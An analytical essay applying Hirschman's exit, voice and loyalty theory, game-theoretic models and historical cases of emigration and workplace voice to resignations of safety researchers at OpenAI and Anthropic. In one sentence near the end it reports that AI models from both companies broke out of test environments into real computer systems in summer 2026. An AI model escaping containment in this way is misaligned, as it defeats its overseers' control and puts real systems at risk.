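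Some people also stay because leaving wouldn't protect them from the effects of what the organisation does. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town where other children are badly taught. Hirschman pointed out that it may be rational for someone in this position to stay if her departure would make the organisation worse. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe would still be exposed to it after resigning, so she has the same reason to stay. Hirschman saw that this argument could excuse almost anything, because the worse the organisation gets, the more important staying seems.

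### Threatening to leave

A member can also threaten to leave unless the organisation changes course. Hirschman discussed this threat in his chapter on loyalty because loyal members are often well placed to make it. It works best from someone who would rather stay but has a real alternative. A member with no attachment may leave without making a threat, and one who would never leave can't make a believable one.

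A threat to leave works only if managers believe it, want to keep the people making it, and hear it while they can still change course. Staff are more convincing when they can name another employer ready to hire them, as most of OpenAI's employees could when they threatened to join Microsoft in November 2023. A threat by one easily replaced researcher will usually be weaker than the same threat by her whole team.

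Managers can weaken a critic by giving her a recognised role. Hirschman was struck by how reluctant American officials were to resign in protest. Some officials who opposed the Vietnam War became the government's accepted doubters. Their colleagues listened politely, knew in advance what they would say and didn't expect them to resign. A safety researcher who objects at every meeting could end up in the same position if her managers are sure she won't resign.

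Hirschman said that easy exit makes people less willing to use voice, but also that the possibility of exit makes their voice more effective. These claims seem to conflict, and two later models help to explain when each holds.

### When a government gives in

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models the choice between exit and voice as a game between a government and a citizen. The government has already taken a benefit from the citizen, such as money or a civil right, whose value is set at 1. The citizen moves first. She can leave, stay and say nothing, or complain. If she complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

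*E* is what the citizen gets by leaving, *L* is what her continued loyalty is worth to the government, and *c* is what she loses by complaining. She gets 0 if she stays without the benefit.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the government gives in | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, the government ignores her and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
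| She complains, the government ignores her and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We can solve the game by starting at the end. A citizen whose complaint has failed leaves only if *E* is greater than 0. If the government expects her to stay, it does better to ignore her, because it keeps both the benefit and the citizen. If it expects her to leave, it gives in only if *L* is greater than 1. So the government yields when the citizen could credibly leave and it values her loyalty more than what it took.

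The citizen can work this out too. Say that leaving is worth 0.5 to her, complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2, and her loyalty is worth 2 to the government. She complains, the government gives in, and she ends up with 0.8. If her loyalty is worth only 0.5, the government would ignore a complaint, so she leaves without making one. If leaving is worth nothing to her, she stays and keeps quiet.

If her loyalty is 2 again but leaving is worth 0.9, she leaves even though the government would give in if she complained, because complaining would get her only 0.8. Clark and colleagues use this result to explain why some wealthy parents choose private schools although they could have forced the public school to improve. Similarly, a safety researcher with an excellent outside offer may leave even when the developer would have given in to a complaint.

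For a developer, 1 might represent what it gains by dropping a safety commitment, and *L* what it would lose if a particular researcher left. *L* is lower when the researcher is easy to replace, so a company with many applicants will ignore more people. Such a company might refuse to change its policy for a hundred junior engineers but give in to the five people it depends on to train its next model.

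Hirschman assumed that decline was an accident that managers would want to correct once they knew about it, but in this game the government causes the decline on purpose. That is closer to a developer's board approving a weaker policy, since the directors have read the text. The directors may still learn from departures how strongly people feel, but they won't be discovering an accidental lapse.

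A longer version of the game starts a step earlier, with the government deciding whether to take the benefit from the citizen. If the government depends on her and she can leave, it never takes the benefit, because it foresees how she would respond, and so she gets her way without having to complain. The strongest evidence of staff power at an AI developer might then be a change that managers considered but never proposed. Public disputes are a misleading sample, because they tend to involve people managers thought they could ignore.

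Silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Quiet employees may be content, may expect managers to ignore them, or may be so powerful that they have nothing to complain about. Under the model, staff who complain in vain probably overestimated how much the company needed them.

Clark and colleagues go further than Hirschman and conclude that voice is entirely ineffective without a credible threat to leave. This contradicts his account of captive voters. The disagreement comes partly from how their game treats complaints. In the longer version, a complaint causes the government some loss, but that loss has already happened by the time the government decides how to respond, so giving in doesn't reduce it.

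Suppose instead that the complaint continues until the government yields, and that this lowers the government's payoff by *p*. Ignoring a captive citizen now gives it 1 + *L* − *p*, while yielding gives it *L*. It therefore yields if *p* is greater than 1, even though she can't leave. A strike or a legal veto can have this effect. Captive members can win if they can make refusal damaging enough, but a letter of complaint may not do that.

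The game also does not show whether the citizen deserves to win. The benefit she wants back might be an unfair advantage over other people. Employees can likewise threaten to leave to protect a safety commitment or to get rid of one.

### Why people who can leave may not organise

Unlike a single citizen, a company's staff have to organise, and *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) adds this step. In the model, an organisation's members and leaders disagree about a policy that determines how they split a total of 1 if the members stay. We can think of the members' share as the strictness of a safety commitment that they want and the leaders don't.

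The members first decide whether to organise, which lowers their payoff by *w*. If they organise, they bargain with the leaders, and the two sides split the gain from avoiding a departure equally. If they don't, the leaders make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is just good enough to keep them. Let *m* be what members would get by leaving and *b* what leaders would get if the members left. Members receive *m* if they don't organise and (1 + *m* − *b*) / 2, before subtracting *w*, if they do. Organising is therefore worthwhile if *w* is less than the difference, (1 − *m* − *b*) / 2.

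In the following invented cases, organising costs 0.2.

| Situation | *m* | *b* | Share if organised | Share if not | Do they organise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor jobs elsewhere, members hard to replace | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Good jobs elsewhere, members hard to replace | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Poor jobs elsewhere, members easy to replace | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |

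The first two cases show how both of Hirschman's claims can be true. Better jobs elsewhere raise what organised members can win from 0.5 to 0.7, so the option to leave strengthens voice once members have organised. But unorganised members now get 0.6, and the extra 0.1 is too little to make organising worthwhile. Members therefore stop using voice, but still end up better off than before.

A quiet workforce can therefore have a lot of influence in this model, but that influence depends on its option to leave. If rivals stop hiring or weaken their own commitments, *m* falls and the leaders can make a worse offer. The members could then organise, but they would have to start from nothing.

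Being easy to replace, by contrast, reduces members' influence. In the last case, leaders hardly mind if members go, so even organised members would get only 0.3, and they don't bother to organise. Gehlbach suggests that this is partly why many Russian workers in the 1990s quietly put up with long wage delays, since the employers responsible often had little fear of losing them.

At a well-funded AI developer, both sides may have good alternatives. If the values of these alternatives, *m* and *b*, are each 0.6, they add up to more than the 1 that the two sides could share by staying together, so no bargain can give both as much as they would get by parting. Gehlbach rules this case out by assumption, because voice would make little sense in it. The case may still arise when three rivals want to hire a safety researcher and her managers would be glad to replace her. Her departure might harm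 outsiders, but the model doesn't include that harm.

The model also includes two kinds of loyalty. One, which Gehlbach calls an "exit tax", makes leaving more painful. The members who have good jobs elsewhere get 0.6 without organising. If loyalty lowers their value of leaving to 0.2, they organise and win 0.5, but the effort takes away 0.2, leaving them with 0.3. The company hears more complaints but adopts a weaker commitment.

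The other kind makes members feel responsible for improving the organisation, which lowers the cost of speaking up. Gehlbach calls it a "voice subsidy". If it cuts the cost of organising from 0.2 to 0.05, the same members organise and win 0.7, which leaves them 0.65 after that cost. An AI developer that wants its staff to defend its safety commitments should therefore encourage this kind. Asking staff to trust the leadership is more likely to produce the first kind.

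In this model, leaders who disagree with their members always gain by making it harder to organise. Making it harder to leave can help or hurt them, because they can offer less to the people who stay, but those people become more likely to organise. OpenAI's old exit contracts, which penalised criticism more than departure, fit this pattern fairly well.

Neither model can represent selective exit. The game with the government has only one citizen, and all of Gehlbach's members are identical and know everything about their leaders, so they all stay. Gehlbach points out that if members differed, leaders might choose to let some leave, perhaps the ones most likely to complain.

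### An example with 1,000 staff

An invented example adds these differences back. An AI developer with 1,000 staff wants to weaken a safety commitment, which would earn it $2 billion. Of the staff, 600 oppose the change, and 200 of those would resign over it. Each departure would cost the company $5 million. The managers will withdraw the change if at least half the staff object, or if the departures would cost more than $2 billion in total.

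| What happens | Staff who object | Cost of departures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 600 | None | Company withdraws the change |
| 200 leave and indifferent people replace them | 400 | $1 billion | Change stands |
| 100 of the 200 stay and indifferent people replace the rest | 500 | $0.5 billion | Company withdraws the change |
| 200 leave and 60% of their replacements object | 520 | $1 billion | Company withdraws the change |
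| All 600 credibly threaten to leave | 600 | $3 billion if they go | Company withdraws the change |

There is only one case in which the freedom to leave makes the objectors lose. They began as a majority but became a minority when the 200 who cared most resigned. The resignations cost the company $1 billion, which wasn't enough to make it change its decision.

A moderate number of resignations is the worst for the commitment. If indifferent people replace everyone who leaves, up to 100 objectors can resign and at least 500 will remain, which is half the staff. More than 400 resignations would cost the company over $2 billion and make the change unprofitable. With 101 to 400 resignations, objectors make up less than half the staff, but too few have left to make the change unprofitable.

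Replacements matter as much as departures. If the company leaves the 200 jobs empty for a while, half of the remaining 800 staff object, so it withdraws the change. If it fills them, it withdraws the change as long as at least half of the new staff object. But a company that has just weakened a commitment may attract fewer applicants who care about it. The 60% in the table is more likely if rivals have also weakened their commitments and their unhappy staff are looking for work.

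The $5 million cost is an average, and a few departures may cost the company far more. If the 200 included scientists whose loss would delay the next model by a year, their resignations could easily cost more than $2 billion. If every departure cost the same, each would have to cost more than $10 million for 200 of them to stop the change.

The rule about half the staff is the most generous assumption. Employees at AI developers usually have no vote on safety commitments, so managers could ignore a majority. If managers cared only about money, they would keep the change in every case except the last, where all 600 threaten to resign. The objectors would then need more than 400 believable threats, but only 200 of them are willing to resign. About 200 others would have to find acceptable new jobs or bluff.

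If the managers do count objections, the 200 could win by staying until the decision is made. Each may still have good reason to leave sooner, because a new employer might not hold a job open for long and a single resignation almost never decides the result. The first 100 resignations change nothing, and only the 101st takes the objectors below half. The company could therefore drop its commitment even if all 200 wanted it kept and each made a sensible career choice.

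## What happened to voice when people left states and ordinary workplaces?

Departures have strengthened voice in some places and weakened it in others. In East Germany, mass emigration helped set off the protests that ended communist rule in 1989. One study links emigration from Sweden to stronger unions among those who stayed, although another economist disputes that link. A study of Italy found that politics changed more slowly where more people left. In workplaces, union members quit less often than other workers, but giving staff seats on the board has changed little.

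### East Germany in 1989

For most of its forty years, East Germany fitted Hirschman's original theory, in which exit weakens voice. West Germany gave East Germans citizenship automatically, and they could keep their language, so leaving was more attractive to them than to other people in the Soviet bloc. Even after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, at least 10,000 people a year moved west, according to figures from Hirschman that Gehlbach cites. Many of them had permission to leave, while other people died trying to cross without it.

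Protest was also unusually dangerous. Troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, and dissidents had no institution as strong as Poland's Catholic Church to shelter them. The government encouraged some of its loudest critics to emigrate, which removed potential organisers without opening the border to everyone. Open opposition stayed weak even when people in neighbouring communist states revolted.

In 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Crowds marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and more than 300,000 people turned out on 6 November, three days before the Wall opened. The 1970 theory implied that the departures would make protest less likely.

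Hirschman had mostly treated exit and voice as alternatives, but he revised his account in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) to describe how they brought down the East German government together. Some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, while others chanted "Wir bleiben hier" ("we're staying here"). Activists later told Hirschman that the second chant could also mean "you won't get rid of us", which the government had reason to find alarming because it had dealt with critics by sending them abroad.

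Departures from East Germany could have encouraged protest by showing those who remained that a government unable to stop the exodus might also fail to stop a march. They also revealed unhappiness that many neighbours had kept to themselves. Loyalty may have mattered too, because as more people left, those attached to the country felt a stronger need to speak up before there was little left to save.

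But protest was becoming safer for other reasons. The Soviet Union had not intervened against reform in Poland or Hungary earlier that year, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported change. The main weakness of East Germany as a test of the theory is that the border and the risk of protesting changed within months of each other, so national events alone aren't enough to tell how much of the protest the departures caused.

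Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim addressed part of this problem in 2003 by comparing local areas within East Germany, which shared a government and a Soviet ally but lost different numbers of people. Gehlbach describes the result as an upside-down U. Areas with more emigration had more protest up to a point, beyond which higher emigration went with less protest.

Such a curve can arise in a hypothetical town with 200 discontented residents. Each departure makes those who remain bolder, so the share of them who protest equals the share of the original 200 who have left.

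| Residents who leave | Discontented residents who stay | Share of those who protest | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 10% | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 180 | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The early departures encourage more people than they remove. After the hundredth, each one removes more protesters than it creates.

Pfaff and Kim's curve shows a correlation, so it doesn't prove that departures caused protest to rise or fall. People may have fled most from places where protest was already hard to organise. Still, the pattern fits Hirschman's earlier account in places that lost many people and his later account in places that lost few.

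More protest also doesn't necessarily mean more reform. Gehlbach contrasts the German result with Leonard Schoppa's work on Japan, which found the opposite pattern for policy reform. Reform was most likely when few people left, because voice was strong, or when very many did, because their departures put pressure on the government. It was least likely in between, much as a moderate number of resignations was worst for the commitment in the example of the 1,000-person company.

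The East German protesters forced concessions. On 7 December the government met the opposition at a "Central Round Table", and they soon agreed on free elections. But many of the opposition's negotiators hoped for something between communism and capitalism, while most of the public wanted West German living standards. The dissidents had stayed to reform their state, but they helped to bring about its end in October 1990, when East Germany joined West Germany.

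### Emigration from Sweden and Italy

About 1.3 million Swedes emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mainly to the United States, equal to a quarter of Sweden's average population over the period. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2016) studied what happened to politics in the places the emigrants left. A later version was published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019.

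Simply comparing places that lost many people with places that lost few could mislead. A harsh local landowner might drive workers abroad and also prevent the rest from forming a union, which would make emigration look bad for unions even if it helped them. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for emigration that had nothing to do with local politics, and found it in the weather:

1. They counted how often each municipality had an unusually frosty month during the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867. These frosts ruined harvests and helped start mass emigration.
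2. They measured the distance to the nearer of the two main emigration ports, Gothenburg and Malmö. A frost led to more emigration from places near a port, where the journey was cheaper.
3. They controlled for the frosts and the distance separately, so that only the extra emigration from the combination of the two counted.
4. They used this combination to predict emigration over the next fifty years. The prediction worked because early emigrants made it easier for others to follow. Up to half of later travellers used tickets that people already in America had paid for.
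5. They compared the predicted emigration with union membership, strikes and votes.

Municipalities with more emigration had stronger labour movements, and more of their workers joined the general strike of 1909. In the 2016 version of Karadja and Prawitz's paper, a 10% increase in emigration raised the left's vote share between 1911 and 1921 by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. They also say that doubling emigration raised membership of unions and the Social Democratic Party by 2.3 percentage points. Their model uses the logarithm of emigration, so the exact figure is about 1.6 points, which is still a large effect.

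Local governments there also spent more on welfare, even in 1918, when a wealthy resident could have up to 40 votes in local elections and poorer citizens could hardly have outvoted the rich. Karadja and Prawitz think local elites made concessions because workers had a better alternative.

Having a way out could also make speaking up less frightening. Swedish employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members. A worker with a brother in Minnesota had somewhere to go if that happened. Unions understood this, and those in Stockholm ran English classes and helped colleagues emigrate.

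In the town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political and union organising. After a clash with the local Social Democratic club in 1906, leading members lost their jobs and others faced eviction. More than a hundred workers left for America. National newspapers reported it, and the employer's reputation suffered badly. But Ljusne had lost many of the people who had dared to confront him.

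Karadja and Prawitz doubt the alternative explanation that emigrants changed politics by sending American ideas home, because emigration didn't increase membership of independent churches or temperance lodges, both of which had strong American influences. They also calculated that the effect on left-wing voting would remain sizeable even if the emigrants' politics had been very different from those of the people who stayed.

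Per Pettersson-Lidbom, another Swedish economist, disputes the main result in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022). He argues that the study ignored moves within Sweden, left out other local differences linked to the combination of frost and distance, and measured emigration with errors that bias the result. He also objects to how it calculated statistical uncertainty. The weather data came from only 32 stations, so neighbouring municipalities often shared the same frost readings and were not fully independent tests.

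Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, had answered an earlier version of the comment. They reported two tests that showed no bias from measurement error, and said their results held under several changes in how they controlled for frost and region. They argued that Pettersson-Lidbom's controls removed most of the variation that the method needs. The dispute is unresolved, and the Swedish result is weaker evidence than its publication in a leading journal might suggest. Even so, the simpler comparison, without the frost method, also found more union membership where more people had left, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of voice.

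Italy is a more recent case. During the recession that began in 2008, many young people, mostly highly educated, left southern Europe for the north. In *Does emigration delay political change?*, Anelli and Peri (2017) compared Italian municipalities that lost different numbers of residents. They used economic conditions abroad, and where each municipality's earlier emigrants had settled, to predict how many people would leave. If Germany was doing well, for example, a town with many former residents there should lose more people than a town without them.

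In parts of Italy where more people left, the share of young people, graduates and women among local elected officials grew more slowly. These areas also had lower political participation, and parties that opposed the status quo won a smaller share of the vote. The central government was more likely to dismiss the local council. According to the publisher's summary on OUPblog, local leaders elsewhere in Italy, especially in the north, were becoming younger and better educated as voters demanded reform.

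Part of this result could simply reflect the number of people who left. If half of a town's young graduates move to Berlin, fewer remain to stand for the council, even if those who stay are as politically active as before. The lower participation is better evidence that voice itself declined, although emigrants who remain on the electoral roll can reduce turnout even if nobody at home loses interest. The method also assumes that older ties to a foreign country affect local politics only through new emigration. Anelli and Peri found no link between their prediction and earlier political trends, which makes this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

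### Why the two countries might differ

The Swedish and Italian results can both be right because different people left. Sweden's first wave of emigrants left in the late 1860s and 1870s, before modern unions had spread, so it can't have included many union organisers. Those emigrants created a network that later workers could use. Italy lost young graduates just as voters elsewhere were electing more people like them.

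Emigration also hurt different people in Sweden and Italy. Swedish landowners depended on farm workers and complained that emigration was making labour scarce. Parliament debated the problem repeatedly, and a government commission eventually produced a 21-volume report recommending reforms to persuade people to stay. An Italian mayor might lose nothing when a young critic moves abroad and even find the next election easier to win.

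The option to leave also protected Swedes more than Italians. Swedish workers who joined a union risked losing their homes, so the possibility of leaving for America made them freer to join. Italians could vote for a new party or stand for the council without that risk, so the chance to move to Germany gave them another option but didn't make it much safer to use their voice at home.

Timing may explain some of the difference. Karadja and Prawitz found almost no effect on labour membership from 1890 to 1895, when the movement was still small, and a clear effect only from 1900. A study of Sweden that stopped in 1895 would have missed the effect. The Italian study covers only a few years of recession, so it can't rule out a later benefit from the networks that young Italians built abroad.

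The possibility of exit can also discourage people who cannot leave. In a book outlined by the University of Oxford, the political scientist Emily Sellars argues that people who can emigrate put less effort into uncertain campaigns at home. Their neighbours see this, expect the campaigns to fail for lack of help, and stop trying too. In Leipzig, by contrast, actual departures persuaded people that others shared their anger.

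### Unions and seats on the board

Workplace studies mostly examine the reverse question of whether giving people a voice makes them less likely to leave. Richard Freeman tested this in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980), using surveys of individual American workers. He found that union members quit less and stayed in their jobs longer than non-members with similar pay and characteristics. The comparison has to account for pay because unions tend to raise wages, which also gives workers less reason to quit.

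Freeman's explanation was voice. A warehouse worker whose supervisor keeps giving her the worst shifts can complain to the supervisor or find another job. If she belongs to a union, she can also file a grievance, a formal complaint that the union takes up with management. If the two sides can't agree, an outside arbitrator may decide the case. This gives her a way to solve her problem without leaving or relying on the supervisor's goodwill.

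Another possible explanation is that people who rarely change jobs are more likely to end up in unionised ones. Freeman tested this in a separate paper by following the same workers over time. He used a fixed-effect logit model, which includes only people who quit in some periods and not in others, to check whether they quit mainly when they had no union. A lasting trait, such as a dislike of change, can't explain a difference between two periods of one person's life. He found that most of the gap in quits came from the effect of unions on workers' behaviour.

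His method can't separate voice from everything else that comes with a union job. Many union contracts give long-serving workers better shifts and more protection from redundancy. Workers lose this seniority if they quit, so they may stay to keep it, which is closer to Gehlbach's "exit tax" than to better voice.

Board seats provide a cleaner test of formal voice, because laws have sometimes given them to workers in some companies but not others. German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A reform in August 1994 ended the requirement that small new corporations give workers a third of the board's seats, but older corporations still had to do so. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded before and after the change. They accounted for ordinary differences between older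 and newer firms by using another type of company that the reform didn't affect.

The study found that companies with worker directors had more capital, such as buildings and machinery, and outsourced less of their work. Economists had worried about the opposite, that owners would invest less if workers had more power to claim the returns. The companies didn't pay higher wages than similar ones, and the effect on profits was unclear. Worker directors seem to have influenced what companies invested in without winning staff a larger share of the proceeds.

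The German study covers fairly small companies in a country where many workers already have other forms of voice, such as works councils, which employers must consult on many workplace matters. Workers' representatives also hold only a third of the seats, so the shareholders' representatives can outvote them. Equal representation, or a veto over particular decisions, might have a much larger effect.

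*Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, tested Freeman's idea more directly. In 1991 Finland gave workers the right to representation on the boards of companies with at least 150 employees, and the study compared how these companies and smaller ones changed afterward. It found no effect on how many people quit, and at most small improvements in job security, health, pay and other measures of job quality. Finland entered a deep recession at about the same time, so the comparison is reliable only if the recession affected larger and smaller companies similarly.

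Freeman's grievance procedures and these board seats both count as formal voice, but they give workers different powers. A grievance can overturn a decision about one worker's shifts. A minority director can ask questions, pass on information and vote, but the other directors can outvote them. If an AI developer gave its researchers a few board seats, they might learn earlier that the company planned to weaken a safety commitment. They could stop the change only if they persuaded other directors or had a veto.

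The workplace studies are also about things that affect workers themselves, such as shifts, wages and job security, while a promise to pause development mainly protects outsiders. Some researchers care a great deal about that promise, but a union or worker director could reasonably put pay or jobs first if most staff wanted that.

### When did exit strengthen voice?

These studies are too few and too different to give a rule, but the emigration cases suggest some conditions that matter.

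| | Exit is more likely to strengthen voice when | Exit is more likely to weaken voice when |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | They weren't going to lead the opposition, as in Sweden's first wave | They are likely leaders, as in Italy |
| People who stay | They could credibly follow | They have no way out and have lost their allies |
| Those in charge | They need the people who might leave | They can replace them or are glad to see them go |
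| What departures reveal | Others are unhappy too, or the leaders are weaker than they seemed | Few people will stay long enough to help |
| Scale | Enough people remain to organise | So many leave that few organisers remain |

In East Germany, the effect of exit depended on who controlled it. The government helped keep the country quiet by choosing which critics to send away. When it lost control of the border in 1989, people of all kinds left at once, which embarrassed the government in front of everyone who remained.

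Exit could strengthen or weaken voice at AI developers. Their researchers often have somewhere else to go, as Swedish workers with relatives in America did. But weakening a safety commitment may drive out the people most likely to defend it, much as Italian towns lost likely reformers. Departures may also reveal less at a company where staff already discuss their disagreements openly than they did in a police state. They could reveal more if employees have been keeping their doubts to themselves, especially if those who leave explain why.

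## Have researchers' resignations protected safety commitments or removed their defenders?

Resignations have done some of both. They led to the founding of Anthropic, gave outside watchdogs experienced staff and drew a lot of publicity. They also shrank the teams at OpenAI that worked on the most dangerous kinds of AI. No developer clearly restored a weakened safety commitment because someone had left in any of the four best-known episodes, and several of the people involved weren't protesting about such a commitment.

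### The founding of Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research, Tom Brown had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Jack Clark had run policy. People usually say they left over safety. Amodei gave a broader reason for giving up on voice, in Hirschman's sense, in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it's better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

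If the people most committed to safety had been the most likely to leave OpenAI, its alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, should have been among the first to follow Anthropic's founders. But by an informal count from Howie Lempel, a former chief executive of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, four of the seven members of the main alignment team stayed and none joined Anthropic. These numbers are tiny, and losing three of seven people would still hurt any team. Even so, Anthropic's founders took away more of OpenAI's skill at training large models than of its main alignment team.

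OpenAI then rebuilt its alignment work. It hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in 2021 to lead alignment, and in July 2023 it put him and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new Superalignment team. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic also influenced OpenAI from outside. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. OpenAI might have written one anyway, because the British government had asked leading developers for such policies before its AI summit in November, but Anthropic had given its rivals a working example to copy.

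### OpenAI in 2024

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Sutskever had led the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman the previous November (Fortune, 2024), but he made no public complaint about safety when he left, whereas Leike did. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his view that OpenAI had been putting products ahead of its safety culture. He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power. Journalists later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the fifth of its computing power it had promised.

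If those reports are right, OpenAI broke that promise while two of its most senior people were still there to defend it, so their staying hadn't protected it. Their departure then removed any chance of reviving it. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment work but left for Anthropic in August, saying that OpenAI had supported that work.

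Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks.

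Kokotajlo's figures imply that OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its staff for at least two years, so about a third left sooner. The difference looks like selective exit, but Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI who was recalling the size of a loosely defined group, and the two estimates don't cover the same people or dates.

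Two later departures show how one exit can lead to another. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he had led a team that considered how OpenAI and society should prepare for powerful AI, and OpenAI closed the team when he left. He said that no leading developer was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher, resigned soon afterwards. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that she was worried about how the culture had changed since so many important colleagues had left. She also thought she could do more for safety outside OpenAI.

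OpenAI did add one check in late May 2024, when its board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until September, when the company described the committee as independent and said it could delay a model's release. The departures may have pushed OpenAI to make these changes, but so may the senators and journalists who were asking about its safety record that summer.

### Two resignations in February 2026

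On 9 February 2026, Mrinank Sharma announced that he was leaving Anthropic, fifteen days before the company's weaker pledge to pause took effect. Since early 2025 he had led its Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing misuse. The letter he shared doesn't mention the new policy, although the timing could suggest a protest.

Landymore reported in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma wrote he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma also warned of several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and said he hoped to study poetry. He might have seen a draft of the new policy, since a company rarely writes such a document in two weeks. But without evidence that it influenced him, we can't say he left over it. It isn't publicly clear who took over his team, and Anthropic adopted the new policy anyway.

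Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI on the same day, saying she did so because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit those disclosures. OpenAI went ahead with the tests. Her complaint concerned privacy and manipulation, which safety frameworks mostly don't cover.

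### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his departure did not remove anyone from Anthropic's safety teams. He forfeited his Anthropic shares because staff had to stay six months before any vested, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He kept his OpenAI shares and later promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations.

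Sources disagree about the day he announced his resignation. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday 7 September, while *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) give Tuesday 8 September. Time zones may explain the difference, since a post made late on Monday evening in California would be dated Tuesday further east.

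Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't properly taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but kept racing because they believed no rival would be as careful. He objected to the race towards AI that can improve itself, which is a broader complaint than one about the wording of a safety framework.

Two of his former colleagues publicly supported parts of this while still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on course to get one. The head of the company's Cognitive Oversight team, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.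 He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Both men were confirming what people at AI companies believe and how poorly anyone understands alignment, which is a narrower claim than Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Coxon's exit still prompted people who stayed to speak up, somewhat as the departures from East Germany encouraged those who remained to say what they thought. The comparison is limited because these employees had much less to fear than East Germans did, and many of their colleagues had already signed an open letter in July.

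Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September, within days of the resignation, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

This sequence doesn't show that Coxon changed Amodei's mind. Over the summer, models from both companies had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The companies had paused some of their work in response, and Anthropic had said it would put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted. Amodei may have been writing his essay for weeks. Coxon could have influenced when Amodei published it or how warmly people received it without being the reason he wrote it.

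Speaking at Stanford University in November, Coxon said he wasn't convinced that he was having more impact than he would have had by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. He also claimed that developers talk about slowing down only to prevent a "mass exodus" of employees. If so, companies' fear of losing employees was already influencing what they said before he left, though he thought it had little effect on what they did. Anthropic's decision later that month to delay training its next model is some evidence that he was too pessimistic.

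### Who does the safety work at OpenAI now?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had created the team in October 2023 to test its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons, and to design safeguards. In response to the report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

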